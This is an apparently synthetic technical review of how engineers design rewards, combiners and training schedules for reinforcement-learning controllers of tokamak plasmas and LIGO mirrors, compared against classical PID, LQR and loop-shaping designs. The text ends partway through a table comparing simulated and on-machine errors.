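# Hand-designed rewards and the hidden engineering in reinforcement learning control of physical apparatus

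## What a learned controller is and which parts of it people design

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical score for each, called the reward, and adjusts itself to score higher. In the last few years engineers have used it to build controllers for machines that are hard to control, including tokamaks, the ring-shaped chambers in which fusion researchers hold hot plasma, and LIGO, the American observatory that detects gravitational waves. Training produces a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that turns measurements into commands. Accounts of this work often suggest that the engineer only has to state a goal. Whether that is true depends on what people put in before and around the training. The natural comparison is with what they put into a classical controller, which engineers design by established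 methods without any learning.

### One loop, three classical designs

A feedback controller repeatedly measures a quantity, compares it with the value that the operators want, and issues a command based on the difference, called the error. One such controller holds the plasma at mid-height in EXL-50U, a tokamak belonging to the Chinese company ENN. A plasma is a gas so hot that its atoms have broken up into charged particles, which magnetic fields can hold away from the walls. A vertically stretched plasma keeps heat in better, but the field that stretches it also makes it unstable. If the plasma drifts up a little, the field pushes it further up, and the displacement grows exponentially. Commands fixed in advance (open-loop control) cannot stop this, because nobody knows beforehand which way the plasma will drift. The controller has to read the height from magnetic sensors and keep adjusting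 the voltage on a coil that pushes the plasma back. Of 251 discharges (single runs of the machine) in one recent period, 38% ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) attributes 77% of those disruptions to vertical drift.

EXL-50U normally runs this loop with PID, short for proportional-integral-derivative control. The command $u$ is a sum of three terms in the error $e$:

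$$u = k_p e + k_i \int e\,dt + k_d \frac{de}{dt}$$

Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, explain what each term of a PID controller contributes. The proportional term pushes against the present error, but on its own it stops short of the target. In their example, gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50%, 33% and 17%, and at a gain of 8 the loop goes unstable. The integral term keeps growing as long as any error remains, so if the loop settles, it settles on the target. The derivative term extrapolates the error slightly into the future and damps the oscillation. The engineer sets the three gains by hand, often starting from a recipe such as the Ziegler–Nichols rules, which derive them from a simple test of how the machine responds (FBSwiki, *PID Control*). Xing and colleagues used a proportional gain of 2000, integral and derivative times of 5 milliseconds each, and a 1-millisecond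 filter on the derivative in their simulated comparison. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than eleven thousand industrial controllers in which 97% of the regulatory ones used PID.

LQR, the linear quadratic regulator, needs a model of the machine: linear equations for how its state $s$ responds to a command $a$. The engineer then writes down a cost, and an equation (the Riccati equation) delivers the gains that minimise it. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, give the cost as a sum over all future steps, to which step $t$ contributes

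$$c_t = a_t^\top R\, a_t + s_t^\top Q\, s_t$$

where $Q$ penalises deviations from the target and $R$ penalises effort. The designer picks both matrices. Hespanha, in a textbook treatment, counts even the list of signals to keep small as a design parameter. Xing and colleagues built an LQR controller for the EXL-50U loop by cutting a model with 386 variables down to two, height and vertical speed. They put a weight of 10 on the squared height error, 0.001 on the squared speed and 0.00001 on the squared voltage. With height in metres and voltage in volts, an error of one millimetre then costs as much as one volt. No law of plasma physics fixes that exchange rate; someone chose it. When the team tried the controller on a simulated plasma from a different discharge, it never stayed within 5 millimetres of the target. So they added the accumulated error as a third variable, gave it a weight of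 its own, and solved the equation again. The new version settled in 79 milliseconds.

Loop shaping works with frequencies instead. Any motion is a mixture of slow drifts and fast vibrations, and at each frequency the loop has a gain, the factor by which a signal grows or shrinks on one trip through the controller and the machine. High gain at low frequencies suppresses drift. At high frequencies the model is usually poor, so the gain should be low there. The engineer draws the desired gain curve $L$ for the loop and divides it by the machine's response $P$ to get the controller, $C = L/P$. In *Loop Shaping*, Bernhardsson and Åström say the engineer has to choose the crossover frequency (where the gain falls through one), the slope there, the slope at low frequencies and the roll-off at high ones.

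The gain curve cannot take just any shape, because a steeper fall in gain delays the signal more. Each extra factor of ten that the gain drops per tenfold rise in frequency adds 90 degrees of phase delay. With enough delay, a corrective push arrives after the error has reversed and adds to it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Control Systems* therefore gives the rule of thumb that a loop should stay stable even if the gain is wrong by a factor of two or the phase by 30 degrees.

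### Replacing the formula with training

In reinforcement learning nobody writes the control law. Engineers write a simulator of the machine and a reward function, the formula that scores each moment of a training run with one number. At each step the policy receives an observation (the set of signals it is allowed to use) and returns an action, such as a coil voltage. The simulator computes what the machine does next, and the reward function scores the result. A run, or episode, lasts until a time limit or until a termination condition ends it early, for instance because the plasma has hit the wall. Thousands of such runs supply the data for adjusting the network's weights. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, write the goal as finding the policy $\pi$ that maximises the discounted return:

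$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T \right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step of the run, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is an average over the randomness in the simulation when the policy is in control. The discount factor $\gamma$, at most one, makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) sets $\gamma$ to 0.99 with steps of one millisecond for a simulated controller of the Chinese tokamak EAST, so a reward 100 milliseconds ahead counts for about a third of an immediate one. The density of the plasma responds to the gas valve over tens to hundreds of milliseconds, so much of a valve command's effect arrives when rewards count for little.

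Vernade and colleagues point out that, apart from the discount, this is the LQR problem with the sign flipped, because a reward is a negative cost. LQR applies only to linear models and quadratic costs, but it gives an exact solution with a proof of stability for the modelled machine. Reinforcement learning can be used with almost any machine that someone can simulate and any reward that a computer can evaluate, but the trained network comes with no such proof.

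Xing and colleagues also trained a policy for the EXL-50U height loop, using a nearly minimal setup. The reward at each step is the amount by which the height error shrank since the previous step. The voltage can reach 180 volts in either direction, and a run stops if the plasma strays 5 centimetres. In simulation on the unfamiliar discharge, this policy used less voltage than PID, but its time-weighted tracking error was about twice as large. Once the team supplied the accumulated error, much as they had for LQR, the error fell to less than half of PID's. The learned controller then ran on the real machine in more than ten discharges. In the seven that the team compared closely, it typically held the height to between 1 and 5 millimetres, about as well as the PID loop had done in the preceding 100 milliseconds, and it used less voltage every time. Control visibly worsened in another part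 of one of these discharges, as the plasma current ramped down. The comparison is fair, but it covers only one quantity over a short window.

Most of the larger controllers come from actor–critic training, which uses two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the discounted return that will follow a given action in a given state. Training shifts the actor towards actions whose estimated returns are high. Only the actor has to run on the machine, where it must produce each command on time, so engineers keep it small but can make the critic much larger. Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, gave the critic for their LIGO controller a memory of past signals. They left memory out of the policy partly to keep it from memorising long-term quirks of the simulation.

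After training, engineers freeze the network so that it stops learning, remove the random variation that helped it explore, convert it into fast code and load it into the machine's control system. A policy trained only in a simulator can fail wherever the hardware behaves differently. The usual protection is domain randomisation, varying the simulator's uncertain parameters between training runs so that the policy learns to tolerate the variation. This helps only with differences that somebody thought to vary. When an early tokamak controller of this kind appeared in 2022, outside scientists cautioned in Physics World's *AI keeps fusion plasma in check* that wider use would depend on better simulators.

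### A plasma and a set of mirrors

The tokamak is one of two kinds of machine that recur in this literature. Magnetic coils surround its chamber, and a plasma current of hundreds of thousands of amperes flows through the plasma itself. The coils and the current together create nested magnetic surfaces, and the outermost surface that closes on itself is the plasma boundary. In the limited state, the boundary touches the wall or a solid piece that protects it. In the diverted state, the coils create an X-point, where the magnetic field in the plane of the cross-section is zero and the boundary crosses itself. Escaping particles then follow the field to a part of the chamber that can withstand the heat. A discharge usually begins limited and becomes diverted, and Adishchev and colleagues note that classical systems handle the change by switching control laws.

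In classical tokamak control, engineers compute a set of coil currents in advance, then design separate feedback loops for plasma current, position and shape. No sensor measures the shape directly, so a reconstruction code infers it from magnetic signals while the plasma is running. At the American tokamak DIII-D, the shape loop uses such a reconstruction and runs at 4 kilohertz, while a separate PID loop controls the plasma's height at 20 kilohertz. The learned controller in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) replaces both loops and the reconstruction.

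LIGO's controllers must hold its mirrors still without adding vibration of their own. Laser light bounces between mirrors along two arms, each about 4 kilometres long, and a passing gravitational wave changes the arm lengths slightly. Even the strongest waves move the mirrors only about $10^{-19}$ metres, while tides and ground vibration are some thirteen orders of magnitude larger. The mirrors hang from chains of pendulums that filter out most shaking above 10 hertz, but below about 3 hertz active control must steady them. Hundreds of kilowatts of light also press on the mirrors and make one of their tilting motions unstable. This tilting, like the plasma's height, needs constant correction.

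Between 10 and 30 hertz, the sensor's own noise is far larger than the tilt it should measure, and a controller that reacts to this noise shakes the mirrors in a band where astronomers hope to observe mergers of heavy black holes. Buchli and colleagues work to two requirements: a residual tilt below 250 billionths of a radian, and control noise in this band at least ten times below the limit set by quantum physics. LIGO's engineers designed the existing linear controller by hand and improved it for more than a decade. It misses the noise requirement, and its phase margin is only 15 to 20 degrees, below the textbook value of 30. On the detector at Livingston, Louisiana, the learned controller cut the injected noise between 10 and 30 hertz more than thirtyfold.

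### "What", "how" and eight places for human choices

The best-known statement of what learning offers comes from TCV, a tokamak at the Swiss institute EPFL. In 2022 researchers from EPFL and Google DeepMind reported in Nature that a single neural network could control all 19 of TCV's magnetic coils. They trained a separate network in simulation for each set of targets and used these networks to produce a wide range of plasma shapes. They argued that learning shifts attention from how the controller should work to what it should achieve, and notably reduces the effort of designing for each new shape. Their most striking case was two separate plasmas in the chamber at once. For this they changed the simulator's starting state and defined a new reward function, whereas a classical design would have required new coil programmes, new estimators and newly tuned gains.

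Similar claims have followed. Buchli and colleagues write that once a model of the mirrors exists, they can fully automate the design of the controller. Adishchev and colleagues write that a scenario for EAST is "specified only by the target waveforms", meaning the desired current, density and shape over time.

In classical control, too, a designer can specify what a controller should achieve without specifying how. The designer of a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) chooses what to penalise and solves an equation for the gains. Reinforcement learning gives designers more freedom in how they state the goal, which leaves them more to decide. Tracey and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2022 controller, say that one of the main obstacles to practical use is the difficulty of writing a reward function that a learner can learn from and that also yields accurate control. Physics World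 described working out the reward function as the first stage of setting up such a controller, with a separate function for each plasma configuration.

Human choices enter at eight places, which the EAST, EXL-50U and LIGO controllers illustrate:

| Place | What people decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward terms | Which quantities count, and how large an error still earns a good score | EAST: plasma current, density, position, boundary, X-points, coil limits and more |
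| Combiner | The rule that merges the terms into one number | EAST: a smooth minimum, which follows the worst term; LIGO: a product |
| Schedule | How targets and rewards change during a run or during training | EAST: an extra reward of 1 at every step once the plasma counts as diverted |
| Observations | Which signals the policy receives, and how much of their past | LIGO: the last 256 readings |
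| Action limits | How large or how fast a command may be | EXL-50U: 180 volts in either direction |
| Termination conditions | Which events end a run early | EAST: a boundary point more than 20 centimetres off target |
| Randomisation ranges | Which parameters of the simulator vary, and how widely | LIGO: the frequency of the mirror instability and the strength of the ground motion |
| Final policy | Which of the trained networks goes onto the machine | LIGO: reward, robustness tests and a look at the noise spectra |

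Some of these entries copy the hardware, as when a voltage limit matches a power supply. Others strongly influence how the controller does its task. The EAST controller's training runs end if the currents in the six central coils spread apart by more than 9.5 kiloamperes beyond their starting value. Adishchev and colleagues explain that this makes the policy use those coils to drive the plasma current and keeps it from using some of them for shaping. The stopping rule thus sets part of the control method, much as a classical designer does when assigning coils to loops.

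Choosing the final policy is easy to overlook because it happens after training. Before running a policy at the observatory, Buchli and colleagues picked a candidate with a high reward and tested it in simulation against disturbances and altered versions of the mirror model. They also measured its control noise in the observation band and inspected its error and control spectra by eye.

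## How physical goals become a single reward

A reinforcement learning agent needs a single reward at each step, but a tokamak controller has to manage the plasma's current, position and shape within the limits of the coils, so someone has to decide how to combine these goals into one number. This section starts with the TCV controller that EPFL and Google DeepMind published in 2022, because several later tokamak teams adopted its reward design with small changes.

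### The recipe from TCV

During training, the simulator contains the complete state of the plasma, so the reward code can use quantities that no sensor on the real machine measures, such as the exact plasma boundary. Tracey and colleagues point out that the reward is no longer computed once the policy runs on the tokamak. A classical shape loop must compute its error in real time, so it can't rely on quantities available only in simulation.

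Every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, the TCV reward code subtracts each quantity's target from its actual value. Some goals have many errors, such as the distances between the boundary and 32 target points around it, and the code first merges these into one. A transform turns each goal's error into a quality between 0 and 1. A combiner merges the qualities, with hand-set weights, into a single number, also between 0 and 1. The team scaled this number so that a perfect second of control earns 100 points, or 0.01 per step. A policy that triggers a termination condition receives a large negative reward.

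The transform contains two numbers for the designer to set, the good and bad thresholds. Written out for an error $x$, a good threshold $g$ and a bad threshold $b$, the version that Tracey and colleagues used amounts to

$$q(x) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{2}{1 + 19^{(x-g)/(b-g)}}\right)$$

An error at or below the good threshold earns 1, and an error at the bad threshold earns 0.1. The 2022 defaults for the plasma boundary were 5 millimetres and 5 centimetres, so an error of 1 centimetre earns 0.84, 2 centimetres earns 0.55, and 8 centimetres earns 0.015. The team considered a shape error of 2 centimetres acceptable on TCV and reached 0.75 centimetres in its basic test on the machine. In later experiments, changing these two thresholds considerably improved accuracy in some cases and worsened it in others.

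The choice of terms took more decisions. Felici (2022), in *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists 18 kinds of reward term for TCV:

- Five describe the plasma as a whole: its current, position, width, elongation (height divided by width) and triangularity, which measures how D-shaped it is.
- Two compare the boundary with the target points, one by distance and one by magnetic flux, which has the same value everywhere on the boundary.
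- Five concern X-points: how many there are, how far they lie from their targets, how close any unwanted ones come to the plasma, and two properties of the flux at the places where X-points should be.
- Three concern how the plasma meets the wall: whether it is limited or diverted, where it touches, and where the legs run that carry escaping particles away.
- Three concern the hardware: the currents in the shaping coils, the difference in current between the two ohmic coils (which drive the plasma current), and voltages beyond the limit.

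The five X-point terms show why one goal can need several formulas. The distance term counts only X-points within 20 centimetres of the target, so when none is that close, it gives the learner no direction for improvement. Another term scores the flux gradient at the target location. This gradient is zero at an X-point and can be calculated whether or not an X-point exists yet.

No single controller needs the whole list. For a simple stabilisation task, Tracey and colleagues took four terms from the 2022 reward for an elongated plasma, two for the plasma (its current and boundary shape) and two for the coils (the shaping-coil currents and the ohmic-coil difference). A full shape-control task needs more terms, which Tracey (2023) lists in *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* as the outline, the active X-point, the passive X-points, the legs, the plasma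 current and steady ohmic coils.

The team added some hardware terms in response to what a trained policy did. Without the ohmic-coil term, the learner tended to use a set of shaping coils for part of the ohmic coils' job. This worked, but it put electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure, so the team added a term that keeps the two ohmic currents close together. Another term steers coil currents away from zero, because TCV's power supplies can stick there when a current changes direction, which the team found hard to simulate.

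A Chinese group also had to deal with coil currents near zero, on the HL-3 tokamak. The reward in *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) combines seven errors, in plasma current and six measures of shape and position, and subtracts a penalty if a coil current crosses zero repeatedly.

Rewards can also be simpler. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* uses a reward that combines the plasma's distances from its target shape and position. It equals 1 when the plasma matches the target and falls to 0 when the two differ greatly. This was enough for a narrower task, in which each policy holds one fixed shape. On the real machine, the better policies kept the boundary within about 1.5 centimetres of the target and the centre within 1 centimetre. A controller that has to build the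 plasma up, reshape it and divert it needs more terms.

### The EAST ramp-up reward, term by term

Adishchev and colleagues give the fullest published inventory, for their simulated EAST controller. The policy takes over a small, round plasma that rests against the inner wall and carries about 41 kiloamperes. Within a 1.2-second run, it must raise the current to between 200 and 350 kiloamperes, raise the density, enlarge and stretch the cross-section, and form two X-points, one above the plasma and one below (a double null). One network handles every combination of targets.

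Each error $d$ passes through a bell-shaped curve called a Lorentzian:

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + (d/\gamma)^2}$$

The designer sets only the margin $\gamma$, the error at which the term is worth 0.5. An error one third of the margin still earns 0.9. The table lists every term, and its last two columns give the errors or currents in three test runs that the team describes in detail and the reward the formula gives for them. The current, position and X-point errors are from the steady phase after the ramp.

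| Term | Margin | Phase | Value in the test runs | Earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma current | 50 kA | both | 2–3 kA; 13 kA in one run | above 0.99; 0.94 |
| Density | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ per m³ | both | 0.1–0.15 × 10¹⁹ | 0.99 |
| Centre of the plasma | 15 cm | both | 0.5–2 cm | 0.98 or more |
| Boundary shape, 8 points | 60 cm | both | 2–4 cm on average, 7–10 cm at the worst point | above 0.97 |
| Flux at the 8 target points | 0.5 | both | – | – |
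| Height of the wall contact | 30 cm | limited | – | – |
| Lower and upper X-point | 30 cm | diverted | 5–10 cm | 0.97–0.90 |
| Flux difference between the X-points | 0.3 | diverted | – | – |
| Spread of the central-coil currents | 9 kA of growth | both | 3.5–4.6 kA | 0.87–0.79 |
| Current in the in-vessel coil | 5 kA | both | below 0.7 kA; 2 kA in one run | 0.98; 0.86 |
| Closeness of any coil to its limit | full reward up to 95% of the limit, falling to 0.05 at 100% | both | at most 89% | 1 |

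Several margins are wide compared with the plasma, whose half-width (minor radius) at the end of the ramp is between 24 and 36 centimetres. The boundary margin is about twice that. The learned controller places X-points to within about 8 centimetres and, in some regimes, holds the current to within about 10 kiloamperes. With a 30-centimetre margin, an 8-centimetre X-point error earns 0.93 out of 1, so removing it would add only 0.07 to the term. With a 50-kiloampere margin, a 10-kiloampere current error earns 0.96. Adishchev and colleagues, who report these accuracies, say that longer training and tighter margins could improve them and that a conventional controller can do better. They consider the learned controller good enough for planning discharges but not for running the machine.

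With the TCV thresholds, the same 8-centimetre error would have earned 0.015. EAST is about twice TCV's size, so a fairer comparison is a 4-centimetre error on TCV, which earns 0.18. The EAST team had reason to be lenient, because its policy starts with no X-points and has to handle a range of shapes, and most of its early attempts would have scored close to zero under strict thresholds.

The margins also set how errors in different quantities trade off against each other. While errors are small compared with their margins, the Lorentzian is close to $1 - (d/\gamma)^2$, which penalises error as LQR does, with a weight of $1/\gamma^2$. On these margins, a current error of 10 kiloamperes lowers the reward exactly as much as an X-point error of 6 centimetres. The table of margins therefore plays the same role as the matrix $Q$ in classical design, and choosing its values is just as much a matter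 of judgement.

In the test runs, the term for the spread of the central-coil currents scored lowest among the terms with reported values. Growth in that spread reduced the reward more than errors in current, density, position or X-points did. Much of the remaining possible reward therefore depended on an engineering preference about the coils, although someone reading only the target waveforms would think the objective concerned just the plasma.

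### Merging terms without letting one pay for another

If the combiner were an average, a policy could make up for a badly placed X-point with an excellent plasma current. Adishchev and colleagues wanted to prevent this and chose a smooth minimum, in which each term $r_k$ gets a weight $w_k$ that shrinks as the term improves:

$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{\beta r_k}}{\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}}, \qquad \beta = -5$$

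The TCV team combined its terms with either a geometric mean or a function called SmoothMax. SmoothMax is the same formula with hand-set weights added, and with a negative parameter it acts as a smooth minimum. Tracey and colleagues explain that when the parameter is near zero, all terms count equally, and when it is well below −5, the reward is nearly equal to the worst term. They rule out positive values, which would favour terms that already score well.

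The combiners give the same plasma very different rewards. The comparison starts with one term at 0.9 and another at 0.3, then raises one or the other by 0.1. The last column has ten terms, about as many as the EAST reward uses at a time.

| Combiner | 0.9 and 0.3 | 1.0 and 0.3 | 0.9 and 0.4 | one at 0.3, nine at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
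| Product | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Smooth minimum, β = −5 | 0.328 | 0.321 | 0.438 | 0.49 |
| Strict minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The mean rises by the same amount whichever term improves by a given amount. The product, which the LIGO controller uses, rises more when the weaker term improves, but it shrinks as terms are added. Ten terms of 0.9, for example, multiply to 0.35. The smooth minimum depends almost entirely on the weaker term. With nine good terms and one bad one, however, it is well above the minimum, because the small weights on the nine good terms add up.

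The second column contains an oddity. Improving the better term from 0.9 to a perfect 1.0 lowers the smooth minimum from 0.328 to 0.321. Differentiating the formula shows why:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial r_k} = w_k\left[\,1 + \beta\,(r_k - R)\,\right]$$

With $\beta = -5$, the bracket turns negative once a term is more than 0.2 above the combined value. Improving that term further raises its own contribution a little, but lowers the reward overall because it shifts weight onto the weak term. If the weak term is stuck at 0.3, the reward peaks at 0.356 when the better term is about 0.56, and improving the better term beyond that lowers the reward. SmoothMax behaves the same way, with a threshold of one divided by the absolute value of its parameter.

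This result comes from calculating with the formula, not from observing a trained controller. The effect is also weak. With the terms at 0.9 and 0.3, improving the bad term raises the reward about twelve times as fast as worsening the good one. A learner that can fix the bad term will do so, but one that hasn't yet found out how would have a slight incentive to do worse on the good term. Tracey and colleagues warn that a strongly negative parameter removes the incentive to improve the other terms and so harms exploration. By this calculation, it can even reverse that incentive.

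In the EAST reward, terms are seldom far enough apart for an improvement in one to lower the combined reward, because the margins are wide and the stopping rules end most bad runs early. The coil-limit term is an exception, since it drops from 1 to 0.05 over the last 5% of a coil's range. A coil at 98% of its limit scores 0.43. If nine other terms then stand at 0.97, the combined reward is 0.63, and improving any of the nine would lower it. The coils in the three detailed test runs never came that close to the limit.

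Wide margins also weaken the smooth minimum when every term is high. Suppose that an X-point is 8 centimetres off, so that its term is 0.93, and nine other terms are at 0.99. The combined reward is 0.98, and improving the X-point term raises it only about 1.8 times as much as improving any other term by the same amount. The smooth minimum is then close to an ordinary average. Adishchev and colleagues expect a converged policy to satisfy all goals to a comparable degree. The formula supports this when one term is poor, but much less so once every term is above 0.9.

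The formula also combines the errors at the eight boundary points, with $\beta = +5$, so that the worst point should dominate. But the exponent acts on distances, and if these are in metres, as the margins are, a difference of 8 centimetres changes a weight by a factor of only 1.5. If seven points are 2 centimetres off and one is 10 centimetres off, the combined error is 3.4 centimetres, against a plain average of 3.0. With the 60-centimetre margin, a plasma with these errors gets a shape reward of 0.997. The test runs show a similar pattern, with worst points about three times as far off as the average. The flux term also scores the boundary and may be stricter, so the way the errors are combined is at most part of the explanation.

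### An extra point for leaving the wall

Even a well-balanced reward can favour the wrong strategy. A policy that keeps the plasma resting against the inner wall, and never tries to form X-points, collects a fairly good reward at every step. Trying to divert the plasma is risky, and the policy gets the chance only after a few hundred steps of good control.

Adishchev and colleagues therefore split each run into two phases, limited and diverted, and some terms count in only one of them, as the table shows. A run enters the diverted phase once the simulator has registered ten diverted steps, consecutive or not, with plasma current above 100 kiloamperes, provided that none of that phase's stopping rules applies. From then on, the policy receives the smooth minimum plus 1 at each step, so its reward per step lies between 1 and 2 instead of between 0 and 1.

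A rough calculation shows the effect of the extra point, assuming that the terms average 0.9 in both phases, that a failed attempt ends the run with no further reward, and that the run is long compared with the 100 milliseconds over which rewards count. Staying on the wall is then worth 0.9 per step, and a successful transition 1.9. Attempting the transition gives a higher expected reward if it succeeds more than 47% of the time (0.9 divided by 1.9). Without the extra point it never would, because success would bring no more reward than staying on the wall.

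The learned behaviour reflects this rule. In all three detailed runs the X-points formed after 0.20 to 0.21 seconds, whatever the final target, at a plasma current of about 100 kiloamperes, the level at which the extra point becomes available. To get there, the policy stretched the plasma much faster than the target waveform specified. Adishchev and colleagues saw this in nearly all versions of the controller, across different settings and random seeds. They acknowledge that the extra point loosens the other goals around the transition, and they suggest that the unusual shape may also make the transition smoother and the plasma more stable. Both explanations may hold, but in either case the policy departed from the operator's elongation waveform because doing so earned more reward. A designer who cared about following the waveform at that moment would have to change the reward.

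The team then tested the policy on 1,024 scenarios spread evenly over the range of targets, each with a ramp of 0.6 seconds:

| Target current | Formed both X-points | Held them at least 0.5 s | Held them to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200–250 kA | 100% | 85% | 73% |
| 250–300 kA | 98% | 84% | 74% |
| 300–350 kA | 59% | 33% | 28% |
| All | 86% | 67% | 58% |

The best predictor of success was the target current combined with the plasma's half-width. Adishchev and colleagues fit a linear rule that the half-width in centimetres should exceed 0.204 times the current in kiloamperes, minus 37.8. At 300 kiloamperes the minimum is 23.5 centimetres, which every target in the range satisfies. At 350 kiloamperes it is 33.7 centimetres, which only the widest plasmas reach. The team believes that the failures at high current density reflect what EAST can do without external heating. That is plausible,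 but a policy trained with a different reward might also get further, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The paper's headline figure of 86% counts a scenario as a success if the plasma becomes diverted at all. The paper also describes everything below 300 kiloamperes as reliably reachable. That is right for forming the X-points, but about a quarter of those runs failed to stay diverted until the end, which is a serious weakness for a scenario that is supposed to lead into a long steady discharge.

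## Shaping and schedules that make a reward learnable

A smaller error never earns less reward than a larger one, whatever thresholds the designer sets for a reward term. Tracey and colleagues therefore expect many settings to lead to roughly the same best policy. Training can still turn out very differently under these settings because a learner improves its policy in small steps. It tries actions close to those it already takes, compares their noisy returns, and shifts towards the actions that did better. If all the nearby policies earn nearly the same reward, this comparison doesn't show the learner which way to shift, even when a much better policy exists further away.

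Loose thresholds cause this problem close to the target, and tight thresholds cause it far away. The table shows the TCV transform applied to a single error, with three pairs of thresholds from Tracey and colleagues' experiments.

| Error | 2022 default: good 0.5 cm, bad 5 cm | Narrow: good 0, bad 2.5 cm | Wide: good 0, bad 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 1 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 0.57 cm | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
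| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| 2 cm | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.37 |
| 10 cm | 0.004 | 0.00002 | 0.10 |

The default gives the same reward for an error of half a centimetre as for no error. The narrow thresholds reward every reduction in error, but moving the plasma from 10 centimetres off target to 5 adds less than 0.01 to the reward. The same move adds 0.27 with the wide thresholds.

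### Seven training recipes on two simulated tasks

Tracey and colleagues tested how much this matters by training five policies with each of three recipes. Their first task is to hold a low-elongation plasma at constant current and shape, starting from a state that already matches the targets. The recipes differ only in the thresholds for the boundary shape. The first uses the 2022 default, the second uses the narrow pair, and the third uses a schedule that starts with the wide pair and shrinks the bad threshold from 10 to 2.5 centimetres over 6 million policy updates. The errors below are averages over the five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

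| Recipe | Plasma current error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.353 ± 0.221% | 0.567 ± 0.221 cm |
| Narrow | 0.238 ± 0.076% | 0.201 ± 0.057 cm |
| Gradual schedule | 0.450 ± 0.321% | 0.490 ± 0.196 cm |

The narrow reward cut the boundary error by 65%. The default had little left to give: its policies settled at 0.567 centimetres, where the shape term already stands at about 0.98. Removing the whole remaining error would add 0.02, and the last half centimetre would add nothing. With the narrow thresholds, going from 0.567 to 0.201 centimetres raises the term from 0.68 to 0.88. (This treats the average boundary error as one distance, whereas the reward code merges the errors at 32 points, so the figures are approximate.)

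The gradual schedule is the more surprising result. It ended on the narrow thresholds and kept them for the last 40% of training, so both recipes finished with the same reward function and hence the same best policy. Yet the schedule's error was more than twice as large, and it wasn't significantly better than the default's. Tracey and colleagues suspect the critic, the network that estimates future reward. While the thresholds move, the critic receives different scores for the same plasma state, and nothing in the training algorithm helps it adjust. The team also didn't update old scores in the stored training data, although stale data eventually dropped out. In addition, the random variation in the policy's actions shrinks during training, so less exploration remains by the time the reward becomes strict. The experiment did not test these hypotheses separately.

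The second task is much harder. In a snowflake plasma, two X-points lie so close together that the magnetic field around them forms a six-armed pattern. The policy has to create the two X-points at a distance from each other and then bring them together. Here the team varied the thresholds for the X-point positions:

| Recipe | Plasma current error | Boundary error | X-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
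| Default | 0.848 ± 1.710% | 1.122 ± 1.460 cm | 0.669 ± 0.491 cm |
| Default, then more training with the default | 0.502 ± 0.423% | 0.723 ± 0.159 cm | 0.541 ± 0.112 cm |
| Default, then more training with narrow thresholds | 0.717 ± 0.624% | 0.845 ± 0.097 cm | 0.289 ± 0.027 cm |
| Narrow from the start | 6.143 ± 4.602% | 4.536 ± 3.268 cm | 1.199 ± 1.102 cm |

The narrow reward had worked best in the holding task, but now its policies typically failed to get the second X-point to the right place. The strict term gave almost no reward for an X-point in the wrong place, and the combiner made this worse because it follows the worst term, which hid progress on the others. Better control of the boundary, for example, might have led a policy towards forming the X-points, but it would hardly have raised the combined reward. Results varied widely between runs, as seen in the wide intervals, and Tracey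 and colleagues think a run under the narrow reward can succeed, but with a lower probability.

Training first with the default thresholds and then with the narrow ones cut the X-point error by 57%, the figure the team highlights. Part of that reduction came from longer training, since extra training with an unchanged reward cut the error by 19%. Compared with the policies given that extra training, those trained with the narrow second stage had 47% lower X-point error, still a large improvement. Their errors in current and boundary were somewhat higher. These differences are within the noise, but they are what one would expect if improving X-point accuracy slightly reduced accuracy elsewhere.

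A designer who wants precision should first ask whether the learner starts near the goal. In the holding task it did, and a strict reward from the start worked best, whereas the snowflake policies had to find the goal first. The experiments leave open whether a sudden change of reward is better than a gradual one, since the team tried the gradual schedule only on the holding task and the two-stage recipe only on the snowflake. Tracey and colleagues write that reward function design "is an art" and that some other structure may avoid the trade-off. They also reduced a lasting error in the plasma current without changing the reward, by giving the policy the average error so far as an extra input.

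### The same policies on the machine

The team then ran some of these policies on TCV for one discharge each. The table compares them with learned controllers that predate the new training software.

| Task and policy | Error in simulation | Error on TCV | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding, boundary: older policy | 0.688 cm | 1.209 cm | 1.8 |
| Holding, boundary: new software, default reward | 0.350 cm | 0.698 cm | 2.0 |
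| Holding, boundary: new software, narrow reward | 0.178 cm | 0.863 cm | 4.8 |
| Snowflake, X-points: older policy | 3.46 cm | 3.66 cm | 1.1 |
| Snowflake, X-points: new software, stricter reward | 0.27 cm | 1.74 cm | 6.4 |

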